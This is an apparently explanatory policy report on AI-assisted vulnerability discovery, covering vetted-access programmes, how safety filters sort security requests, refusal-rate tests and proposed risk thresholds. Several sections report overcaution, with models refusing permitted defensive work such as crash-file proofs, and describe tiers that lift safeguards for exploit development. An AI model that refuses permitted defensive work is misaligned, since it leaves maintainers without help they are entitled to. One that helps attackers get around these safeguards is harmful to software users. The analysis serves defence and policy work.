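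In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

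The companies defended the testing itself, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), an essay by Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Goldwasser supported closer coordination with security agencies and care over when and how to disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, but she distinguished these measures from slowing discovery. She argued that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

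Her argument also applies to software flaws, but the case for slowing down is stronger in cryptography because repairs take longer. Fixing the photo viewer takes one new line of code, while replacing a widely used type of encryption means changing browsers, banks, phones and old equipment worldwide. No update can protect messages that somebody has already recorded and may decrypt later. In the model of the race, attackers searching at the original rate have a 2.5% chance of rediscovering a flaw during a three-month repair and a 39% chance during a five-year repair. A leak would be worse because it would give attackers the weakness immediately.

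On the other hand, the laboratories' findings gave organisations a reason to begin the long move to post-quantum cryptography. On December 2, the findings led the NSA to urge an immediate move, sooner than even the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their changeover forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If the laboratories had never looked for weaknesses, they would have kept the slower schedule, and a foreign laboratory might have found the same weaknesses and kept them secret.

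Confining the work to a small, well-guarded team addresses the fear of theft while keeping this benefit. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the NSA is also considering broader rules. According to Faisal, these could require security clearances for sensitive research and limit how far ordinary customers can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Depending on its wording, the limit on customers could stop university cryptographers from using AI to test new ciphers for weaknesses before anyone adopts them.

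American controls on cryptography have left lasting weaknesses before. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies shipped browsers with weak versions for export. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak versions and that attackers could force connections to use them. The NSA's proposals would limit the search for weaknesses rather than weaken the products themselves, as the export controls did. People could then go on trusting a broken cipher because only a few cleared teams had been able to test it.

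The proposed rules would also let the NSA see significant findings first. Because the agency breaks codes, it would have to choose between using a weakness and disclosing it, as it already does with software flaws.

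## Can vetted access keep discovery in defenders' hands?

Vetted access can't keep most vulnerability discovery in defenders' hands, because anyone can find ordinary flaws with free AI models. It does more to control the hardest discoveries and exploits for well-protected software, where restricted models still outperform free ones. AI developers have nevertheless made it their main way to support defence while limiting misuse. They filter security requests by default and lift some of the blocks for users who show who they are and what work they do.

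### How a filter sorts security requests

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of what the model's filter should block. Anthropic sorted security work into four categories and called two of them "dual use" because the work helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
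| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow in general, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Writing secure code, fixing known flaws, responding to break-ins, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

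Defenders do some of the prohibited work too. A penetration tester, for instance, may hide from antivirus software to check whether a company would notice a real intruder. Anthropic blocked this work anyway because it thought attackers would gain far more from it than defenders.

No filter sorts requests perfectly, so Anthropic had to choose which mistakes to accept. It set Fable 5's filter to block any request that did not look very clearly safe. The filter therefore blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, in case some are not. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin. Suppose attackers wrote 100 of 100,000 security requests. A filter that blocks 99 of those 100 and a tenth of the rest would block nearly 10,000 harmless requests. Vetted access lets a developer exempt some of the legitimate users affected without loosening the filter for everyone.

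Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to help find flaws that other models could find, but not the very complex ones that usually take a top expert. This rule for discovery was especially hard to apply because the request looks the same in both cases. A maintainer would ask the same question about the photo viewer, whose missing length check is easy to spot, as about FFmpeg, whose slice-number bug went unnoticed for about 16 years. The filter would have to assess the answer instead of the request. That may be why Fable 5.1 uses the simpler test of whether the user has supplied source code.

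The filters also stop work that Anthropic considers harmless. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Users can now apply for verification to reduce interruptions during incident response and malware analysis, even though the July list classed both as benign. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

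### What the access programmes require

Anthropic selected the first participants in Project Glasswing, which began in April with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported.

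The company switched to open applications in October. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered one level of access to Opus and Sonnet models only, now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members are moving to the top tier.

OpenAI's programme developed similarly. In May, its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme gave verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with safeguards better suited to their work, and gave a few of them a more permissive model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster*. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot for governments and trusted partners in July, and Google opened its Fairwind Program in September.

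| Programme | Who can apply | Main requirements | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, multi-factor login, a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of past security work | Penetration testing and exploit development |
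| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers, with permission |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, monitoring, legal attestations, hardware security keys for individuals | General models with fewer filters, for finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches |
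| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | As for Blue, for work that needs more advanced abilities | Models trained for vulnerability research, exploit development and security testing |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms | Background check on the organisation, secure login, access for internal security teams only | A Gemini security model and the CodeMender repair agent |

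Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence a company must supply for its own red team. The company must show that it has a real security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. It must also name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must prove the team's skill with, for example, professional certificates, published research or a redacted report.

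Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. This list is much shorter than Fable 5's prohibited category. The list does not mention malware or hiding from antivirus software, and Red Team Access allows customers to develop offensive tools.

An identity check can't establish how someone will use their access. Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves, so OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on December 15. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but for many other controls it relies on organisations to attest that they have them.

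Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes stricter limits on sharing. Partners must track which employees use the model and may not sell or pass on their access. They may simulate attacks, analyse malware and reverse-engineer programs, but only for defence or academic research. By launch, Google had more than 650 partners.

With fewer safeguards, an AI agent's own mistakes can also do more harm. OpenAI added a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in to the training of GPT-6 Cyber, its newest restricted model. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, the aim was to make it better at following instructions about which systems it may touch.

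### What verification changed in tests

The clearest evidence of how Anthropic's access tiers differ comes from a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt, The Hacker News reported. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

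The tasks behind these results came from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. They were not ordinary defensive work, so the results do not mean that people with Defense Access lose 92% of their work. Each scenario has several phases and follows an attack tree, which sets out the possible routes to a goal and what the attacker needs at each step. Finding the photo website's missing ownership check would be only the start of such a scenario. The model might then have to find a password in somebody's private captions, log in as an administrator and move on to another machine.

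Defense Access does not cover attacks like these, so the filter was working as intended in most of the 46 blocks. The four tasks it let through could be more worrying, depending on what they involved. The important result for penetration testers is that Red Team Access did not reduce the model's performance on this test. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access stops someone from confirming a crash or checking a patch. Anthropic warns that its safeguards still block some permitted work in all three tiers, but it gives no rate.

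OpenAI reports a similar jump between access tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a set of requests for advanced techniques, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. In Daybreak Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference because it removes the filter around Sol but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. OpenAI trained a separate model for Red to get past those refusals. Anthropic instead offers the same models in every tier and changes the safeguards around them.

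People who mainly want to find flaws seem to lose much less by staying in Blue. In one OpenAI test, models searched a code project that contained a known vulnerability and reported what they found. Sol scored higher than the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better when models had to demonstrate new flaws with the most damaging exploit possible.

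### Who is left out

The volunteer who maintains the photo viewer can now get into Anthropic's Defense Access programme, which is open to individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The volunteer needs a paid account and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. These requirements are modest for one person, but they exclude anyone who works under a pseudonym and won't reveal their identity to the company.

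Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, the tier that covers exploit development, so a lone bug bounty hunter can use Claude to help confirm a vulnerability but not to develop an exploit. That matters most for the largest rewards, such as the $250,000 XBOW earned for its attack on Chrome. Fairwind is for organisations. Daybreak Red does accept approved individuals, although OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a limited number of customers.

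Small security firms have a harder time qualifying for Red Team Access than large ones. A firm can qualify with a single proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a published vulnerability. Without one, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and supply evidence of recent work. A new firm could easily fall short of these requirements even if its founders were experts. Reviews, which are meant to take two weeks, are also running late because of high demand.

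Firms that are granted access need a second approval before they can use Claude for clients. Anthropic allows services in which the firm's own staff run the model and review everything the client receives. It also allows some defensive products, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

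Researchers abroad can apply to Anthropic with a passport or national identity card. Their position is weakest in the top tier, where the US government takes part in every review. A team that tests a foreign country's power grid would depend partly on American officials. The suspension in June showed that foreigners can also lose access to a model overnight.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford high-tier contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on lack comparable budgets. Independent maintainers are left to deal with other people's automated searches. Anthropic and OpenAI were already accepting individuals when O'Shei wrote this, which answers part of the criticism, but a volunteer with a verified account still needs time to use it.

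#### Bringing the results to people without access

AI developers can also search the software themselves. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by the company's strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel while demonstrating GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson wrote that all the flaws found in that demonstration had been reported and patched by November. In that case, Linux users benefited from a restricted model without having access to it.

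Another approach is to restrict the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly. The company is therefore building Mythos 5 into other firms' products, where a customer might receive only a patch or an alert. Its own Claude Security service uses Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code and list flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but a person must approve each patch.

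This design keeps customers from asking Mythos 5 for an exploit, but they still learn where the flaws are and could use another model to write one. Anthropic intends the service for code its customers own, but anyone can copy open-source files and present them as their own, which is also a problem with Fable 5.1's source-code rule.

Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing, and in August it announced a fund offering $35 million in Claude credits. The fund supports organisations that patch widely used projects, automate repairs or make software resistant to whole classes of attack. It will start with a small number of large grants, so most volunteers will benefit only if a recipient works on their project. The credits pay for using a model, but maintainers were already short of time to review model output.

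Anthropic has widened access since April. In June, it promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to give priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, in the United States and overseas. By October, any qualifying individual could apply. Staging access gives early users time to fix flaws before more people can look for them, but leaves those who join later exposed for longer. Google similarly reserves its strongest security model for Fairwind partners and offers its other cloud customers CodeMender with publicly available models.

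### AI companies as gatekeepers

Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In June, Axios argued in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that access to models now matters too, which gives AI companies power over the whole industry. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also noted that selective access lets developers limit misuse while still making money from their most powerful models.

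AI developers sell their own security products, so they may be choosing which competitors get the best tools. In the autumn, OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared they would be training a rival to their own businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The original message, however, had listed safeguards against misuse as just one of the planned improvements.

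In a paper published by Aspen Digital, four employees of the American cable company Comcast argue that no individual company should decide who gets early access. They warn that AI developers can't know all the software that telephone networks, power companies and banks depend on, and so may leave a whole sector unprotected without realising it. If developers keep their reasons secret, a rejected company can't tell whether it was turned down because it posed a risk, seemed unimportant or lacked the right connections. Any competitor that did get access gains a commercial advantage.

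They propose public rules modelled on coordinated disclosure. The rules would say who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and how to deal with misuse. They don't want a new licensing system, and suggest that existing bodies linking government and industry could coordinate the process. Comcast has an interest in the outcome because it runs the kind of network that such rules would probably favour, but its competitors would benefit from clear criteria too.

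Anthropic's October terms already meet some of these demands. Applicants can read what evidence each tier requires and how long a decision should take, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic wrote the rules, and it can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Google directs applicants to their Google Cloud account team, which ties access to being a customer.

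A public body would still need the developers' help, because they run the models and can see how people use them. It might also decide more slowly, which matters because defenders have only a limited head start. Letting companies make the decisions under rules set in public, with rejected applicants able to appeal to someone outside the company, would avoid some of that delay. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects such as Glasswing.

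### What people can find without vetting

Restricting the strongest models protects software only from flaws that other models can't find. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience describes finding a real vulnerability in six hours with two free AI models.

Gemini 3.8 Flash advised Otto against targeting abandoned software, where a flaw would matter little, and suggested plugins for WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Otto chose WPIDE, a plugin with more than 40,000 active installations that lets administrators edit files and run code on their site. Gemini then told Otto to search the plugin's code for a label that marks functions a browser can call, though Otto didn't know what the label meant.

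The AI also explained nonces, tokens that help a site check that a request came from the intended page. If the site doesn't check them properly, an attacker can trick an administrator's browser into sending a command the administrator never meant to give. Otto found a flaw of this type, called cross-site request forgery. A security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of receiving the report, and the flaw was given an official vulnerability number.

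This is one case, and a reporter who had found nothing might not have written about it. The flaw was also of a familiar type, in software that experts examine far less closely than Chrome or Linux. Still, it shows that vetting can't stop beginners from finding ordinary flaws. Otto reported the flaw, but someone who wanted to exploit it could have followed the same steps without an identity check.

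Tests of more capable free models suggest the same. BB Arena has AI agents attack 100 private test websites without access to the source code. An agent solves a site only if it proves all four stages of an attack. In results updated on November 25, Claude Opus 5 solved 22 sites, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 12. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Kimi usually publish the models' weights, so people can run them without a developer's filter or identity check.

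Some of these scores may understate ability, because a model that refuses a task can't solve it. None of the restricted models appears in the top five, so the ranking doesn't show how far ahead they are. It does show that a leading public American model has little or no advantage over the best Chinese ones at this kind of attack. Cheap models are also improving quickly, and by August researchers were increasingly worried about them, as Johnson reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026).

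Restricted models still have an advantage on difficult targets. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla had already searched with Mythos Preview. In the tests on compiled programs described earlier, Kimi K3 triggered most of the flaws but exploited none. Vetting can therefore delay attacks on well-protected software more than it can delay the discovery of flaws.

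That advantage shrinks as free models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around a filter accounts for this by comparing what a user gains with what other tools can already do. One example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. If a model had helped someone find it before then, the gain would have been large. The same answer would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

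If the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag also held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, a similar model would have become available for anyone to download between August and November. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers still had no recorded fix in September, after that period had begun.

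## Which trigger would catch the danger and spare the defence?

A trigger that fires only when a model can both find new flaws and build working exploits for them comes closest to catching dangerous models while sparing most defensive work. It suits browsers and operating systems better than websites, where proving a flaw often means exploiting it. A trigger that fires on any discovery would catch almost every modern model, while one that requires a complete attack would fire late. Developers could also compare a model's discoveries with those of its competitors, or with how quickly flaws are repaired, but both measures depend on events outside the model.

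### Any new flaw

A trigger that responds to any vulnerability discovery would give the earliest warning. The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them narrowed within months in 2026, so a developer that waits for working exploits may get little notice.

None of the six leading developers uses this trigger. Magic, a company that builds AI for programmers, comes closest. In its policy, one sign of a critical model is that it makes finding zero-days at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

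Testers would first have to decide what counts as a discovery. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes between a candidate report (only a suspicion), an accepted vulnerability (confirmed by the maintainer) and an exploitable vulnerability (one with a credible route to attack). The choice makes a large difference, since Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of its models' candidates by September. Magic's version also needs an estimate of what the search would cost an attacker without the model.

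This trigger would have fired too early, even before Big Sleep's first find in October 2024. In the summer of 2024, a system in DARPA's contest used a language model to find and patch a flaw in SQLite, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum. By the following spring, researchers at UC Berkeley had found 15 zero-days with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trigger that fired for those models could not have singled out Mythos Preview in 2026.

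Supporters of a discovery trigger could reply that it need not restrict anyone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks have tiers that prompt action well before the risk becomes intolerable. Discovery could be the lowest tier and lead only to more tests, which would delay defenders a little. Any stronger consequence would be hard to justify for an ability that is already so common.

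### Flaws that other models miss

Anthropic meant Fable 5's filter to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would not easily find. It wrote this rule to sort requests, but a safety framework could use the same criterion as a trigger.

The argument for this trigger is that a block hinders attackers only if they can't find the same flaw with another model. If free models can already spot the photo viewer's missing length check, an attacker will use one of them, so blocking Fable 5 would hinder only the maintainer. If Fable 5 were the only model that could find the FFmpeg flaw, a block would keep that flaw from attackers too. Anthropic adds that security researchers and the US government have long thought that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm.

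Let F be the set of flaws a model can find, and B the set that other available models and tools can find at the time. The rule covers

F \ B

which means the flaws in F that are not in B. A model's position can therefore change even though the model stays the same.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, finding the flaw earns a model a high score in December 2021 but zero today, because B has since grown to include the flaw.

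To apply such a trigger, a developer would have to run its model and the available alternatives on the same software, with equally good tools, and compare what they found. Anthropic did something similar after the June order, when it showed that weaker models could find the software flaws described in Amazon's report. This comparison is easier for a few known flaws than for everything a new model might find. A competitor's filters can also make its model look less capable than it is.

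#### When a competitor raises the level

Under this trigger, the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Suppose the trigger fires when a model finds at least 10 more of the 100 flaws in a test than the best model already available. If each of eight releases finds 9 more than the one before, public models go from finding 10 flaws to 82, and the trigger never fires.

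*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which each model looks only slightly riskier than the last but the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call it a "boiling frog" effect. They also fear a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. They point out that no regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

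How much a competitor's release matters depends on whether attackers would switch to its model. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same: attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The first two mostly hold for finding flaws, since public rankings name the best free models and anyone can download them, although running a large one takes expensive hardware. The third does not, because an attacker could find a flaw with one model and have another write the exploit. A competitor's release therefore weakens the case for a restriction, but the restriction would still have some effect.

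A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before generative AI, would keep the permitted level from gradually rising. But a developer that used it to decide what to block would deny defenders help that attackers can already get for free. It makes more sense to use the current baseline to decide what to block and the fixed one to track how far the total danger has grown. The current baseline should count only models that anyone can use, so that a competitor's restricted model does not raise it.

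Williams and colleagues describe further limits in OpenAI's framework. Before OpenAI could relax its safeguards because another developer had weaker ones, it had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and announce the change. It also had to remain more protective than the other developer.

#### When the blocked flaws are the most valuable

The hardest flaws to find are often the ones defenders most want found. This rule would have kept a public model from finding the long-hidden flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD.

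However, if no other model can find a flaw, attackers who rely on AI probably can't find it yet either. A delay of a few weeks then does little harm, unless a skilled person finds the flaw by hand. A delay does much more harm once free models can find the flaw too, perhaps within months. The rule is therefore reasonable only if somebody uses the strongest model to look for hard-to-find flaws before then.

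Project Glasswing shows that this can work for large companies. Mosk found that, compared with Chinese technology companies, those with access disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact vulnerabilities, and that they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, changed where they looked. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They moved to software that the model had not yet searched, which spread some of the benefit beyond the selected companies.

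### Flaws with working exploits

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all have thresholds that combine finding flaws with exploiting them. Models such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 look alike when they only search for flaws, but differ when they have to write exploits. Defenders can confirm and fix most memory flaws without an exploit.

It is hard to decide where a proof ends and an exploit begins. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security experts assessed 430 known flaws. They judged, on a four-level scale, how much work would remain for an attacker who had the simplest adequate proof of each flaw. The last column here applies their scale to the photo examples.

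| Level | What the proof provides | Photo example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real, but no control | A picture that crashes the viewer |
| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | Chosen values in a few bytes beside the caption |
| 3 | A reusable ability | A way to write anywhere in the viewer's memory |
| 4 | The attacker's goal, or very nearly | A stranger's private caption, read from the website |

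Saebo and colleagues put their main dividing line between levels 2 and 3, and tested it by giving proofs to two freely available models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. With a level 4 proof, each model built an exploit for 26 of 27 flaws. Without a proof, DeepSeek built exploits for 15 and MiMo for 21. With a level 3 proof, DeepSeek's successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. Neither model built an exploit for any of the nine level 1 flaws added for this experiment. A crash file therefore seems to help an attacker much less than a level 3 or 4 proof does.

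Pairs of experts chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, but they landed on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. A developer could use such a scale, but borderline cases would need a second opinion.

The strongest objection is that many flaws can't be proved harmlessly. Of the 430 proofs, 273 (63%) were at level 3 or 4. Nearly half of the flaws came from a collection of web applications and online services, where even a simple demonstration can be a break-in. A trigger that counted every exploit would fire for models whose most serious exploit is reading a caption on a badly built website.

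Developers can avoid this by counting only exploits against well-protected software, as OpenAI does at its Critical level, but such a trigger would miss exploits against neglected software. Meserole warns that small water, energy and health organisations, which skilled attackers once had little reason to target, will become more attractive as attacks get cheaper. These organisations need faster repairs more than a lower threshold. Free models can already exploit many easy flaws, so restricting the strongest models would do little to protect them.

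Even a well-placed trigger can lead to safeguards that block the wrong requests. Saebo and colleagues also tested which requests ten models would refuse. Astra refused only 5 of 430 requests to find and explain a flaw in source code, but it refused every request for a proof, including the 157 at levels 1 and 2. Its safeguards therefore allowed basic discovery but blocked the crash file that a maintainer would use to confirm the flaw and test the fix. Four other closed models also refused every request for a proof, and Opus 5.5 refused 62% of all safe requests. The three models with downloadable weights refused almost nothing and completed about 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

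### Flaws found faster than maintainers fix them

A trigger could fire when a model lets attackers find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them, as in Meta's January threshold. Two other works support more attention to repair. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* treats how fast defenders can fix flaws as the central problem, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that the old routine of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks and months no longer works.

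A developer would have to compare three speeds: how fast an attacker with the model could find and exploit a flaw, how fast maintainers could release a fix, and how fast users would install it. It could estimate the attacker's speed by running the model on old releases and counting the flaws it finds that people discovered and fixed only later, provided the model had not learned about them in training. The other two speeds vary widely between programs. Mosk's companies kept up with the extra discoveries, but many volunteers did not, so a single verdict on a whole model would miss most of this variation.

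This trigger can also fire because defenders are doing their job. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic's ledger gained about nine reports for every fix. If that had led Anthropic to limit access, maintainers would have lost a tool that writes patches, the queue of unfixed reports would have grown, and the trigger would have stayed on.

When discovery outpaces repair, the developer could have to supply tested patches with its reports, pay for maintainers' time or give defenders a longer head start. The measure is a good guide to where help should go, so it should trigger these requirements rather than the model's withdrawal.

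### Complete attacks without human help

A trigger based on a model's ability to carry out a complete attack would leave almost all work on finding, proving and patching vulnerabilities unaffected. It would mainly affect agents that imitate a whole break-in to test an organisation's defences. The Frontier Model Forum reports general agreement that a model with this ability needs more safeguards, and both OpenAI and Meta have included it in their thresholds.

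Testers use simulated networks to measure how well a model can carry out an attack, and this can make the model look more dangerous than it is. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but nobody was defending the network.

The main objection is that serious harm can occur before this trigger is met. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* focuses on the point at which AI makes the hardest parts of an attack cheap enough to use widely, even if a person still does the rest. This trigger therefore works best as a backstop to an earlier one.

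### The same cases under each trigger

Jackson and colleagues complain that thresholds often fail to specify whether they apply to a model alone or to a model with its tools and users. In the table, each case is judged as a whole system. Fable 5 is judged with its filter on, based on the flaws described in Amazon's report.

| Case | Any new flaw | Flaws other models miss | Working exploits | Faster than repair | Complete attacks |
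|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, October 2024 | Fires | Probably not | No | No, SQLite had a fix that day | No |
| Atlantis, AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Fires | Probably not, it used commercial models | No | No, it also wrote patches | No |
| XBOW's attack on Chrome, August 2026 | Fires | Probably not, it used a public model | Fires | No, Google fixed the flaws | No, people guided the work |
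| Fable 5, June 2026 | Only if known flaws count | No | Only if an easy exploit counts | No evidence | No |
| Astra, August 2026 | Fires | Probably | Fires | Unknown | Unclear |

The exploit trigger catches Astra and spares Big Sleep and Atlantis. It also catches XBOW, despite XBOW's reports to Google, because it tests only ability. Amazon's threshold might spare XBOW because it also requires a gain over public tools.

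Fable 5's result depends on its filter. Without the filter, Fable 5 is Mythos 5, which could take control of programs that Opus 5 could not, so it would probably have met the exploit trigger. A framework therefore has to specify whether the trigger applies to a model before or after safeguards are added.

Defenders' losses depend as much on the consequence of meeting a trigger as on the trigger itself. In the next table, a halt means nobody can use the model, including its developer.

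| Case | Loss from safeguards | Loss from limited access | Loss from a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Little, since Google can exempt its own staff | Little for Google, more for outsiders using the same model | The SQLite flaw might have reached an official release |
| Atlantis | Possibly the crash files it uses to confirm flaws and test patches | Little for vetted teams, more for people who download the system later | All the patches that relied on the model |
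| XBOW | The demonstrations that keep out false reports | Little if XBOW qualifies, much for a lone bug hunter | Three Chrome flaws stay open until someone else finds them |
| Fable 5 | More blocked coding and debugging, as happened in July | The model, for everyone outside the approved group | The model, for everyone, as happened to users in June |
| Astra | Proofs and exploits, for people without vetted access | Advanced security work, for all but the first testers | The browser and operating-system flaws it found |

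### Counting what defenders gain

Every trigger so far measures danger, with the benefit to defenders left for a later decision. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers "must also weigh and consider defender benefits", but gives no method for doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves open how to judge whether a defensive use of AI improves security overall.

Saebo and colleagues score each model on the share of safe requests it completes and the share of risky ones, and they want developers to run such tests before release. A developer could then require a high score on safe requests and a low score on risky ones. A filter that refuses everything would fail the first requirement. But the method counts requests, so help with a trivial bug counts as much as help with a flaw that threatens millions of people.

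Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with probabilities, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the chance of each depends on the ones before it. They demonstrate it on phishing, but it could also represent the photo viewer. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, a 20% chance of then building an exploit, and a 40% chance that users are still unpatched by that time. The chance of a successful attack is

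0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4%

Suppose that releasing a stronger model raises the attacker's chance of finding the flaw to 80%, but helps the maintainer so much that the chance of users being unpatched falls to 10%. The result is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.6%, so the release makes users safer. If the chance of being unpatched fell only to 30%, the result would be 4.8%, and the release would make users less safe. These numbers are invented, but a threshold could count repair directly in this way.

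Other proposals concern timing. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US policy institute IAPS, supports giving defenders stronger models first, and Meserole calls this one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of an AI system's weights and finds that giving defenders a period of early access works best under its main assumptions. When it varies those assumptions, each policy it compares works best in some cases.

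Anyone setting a threshold that accounts for benefits must also decide whose benefits to include. IAPS argues that AI developers have limited insight into national security risks, which is a reason to involve governments. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that one country's export decision can leave defenders in another without the tools their attackers use. A US agency that counted only American defenders would underestimate that loss.

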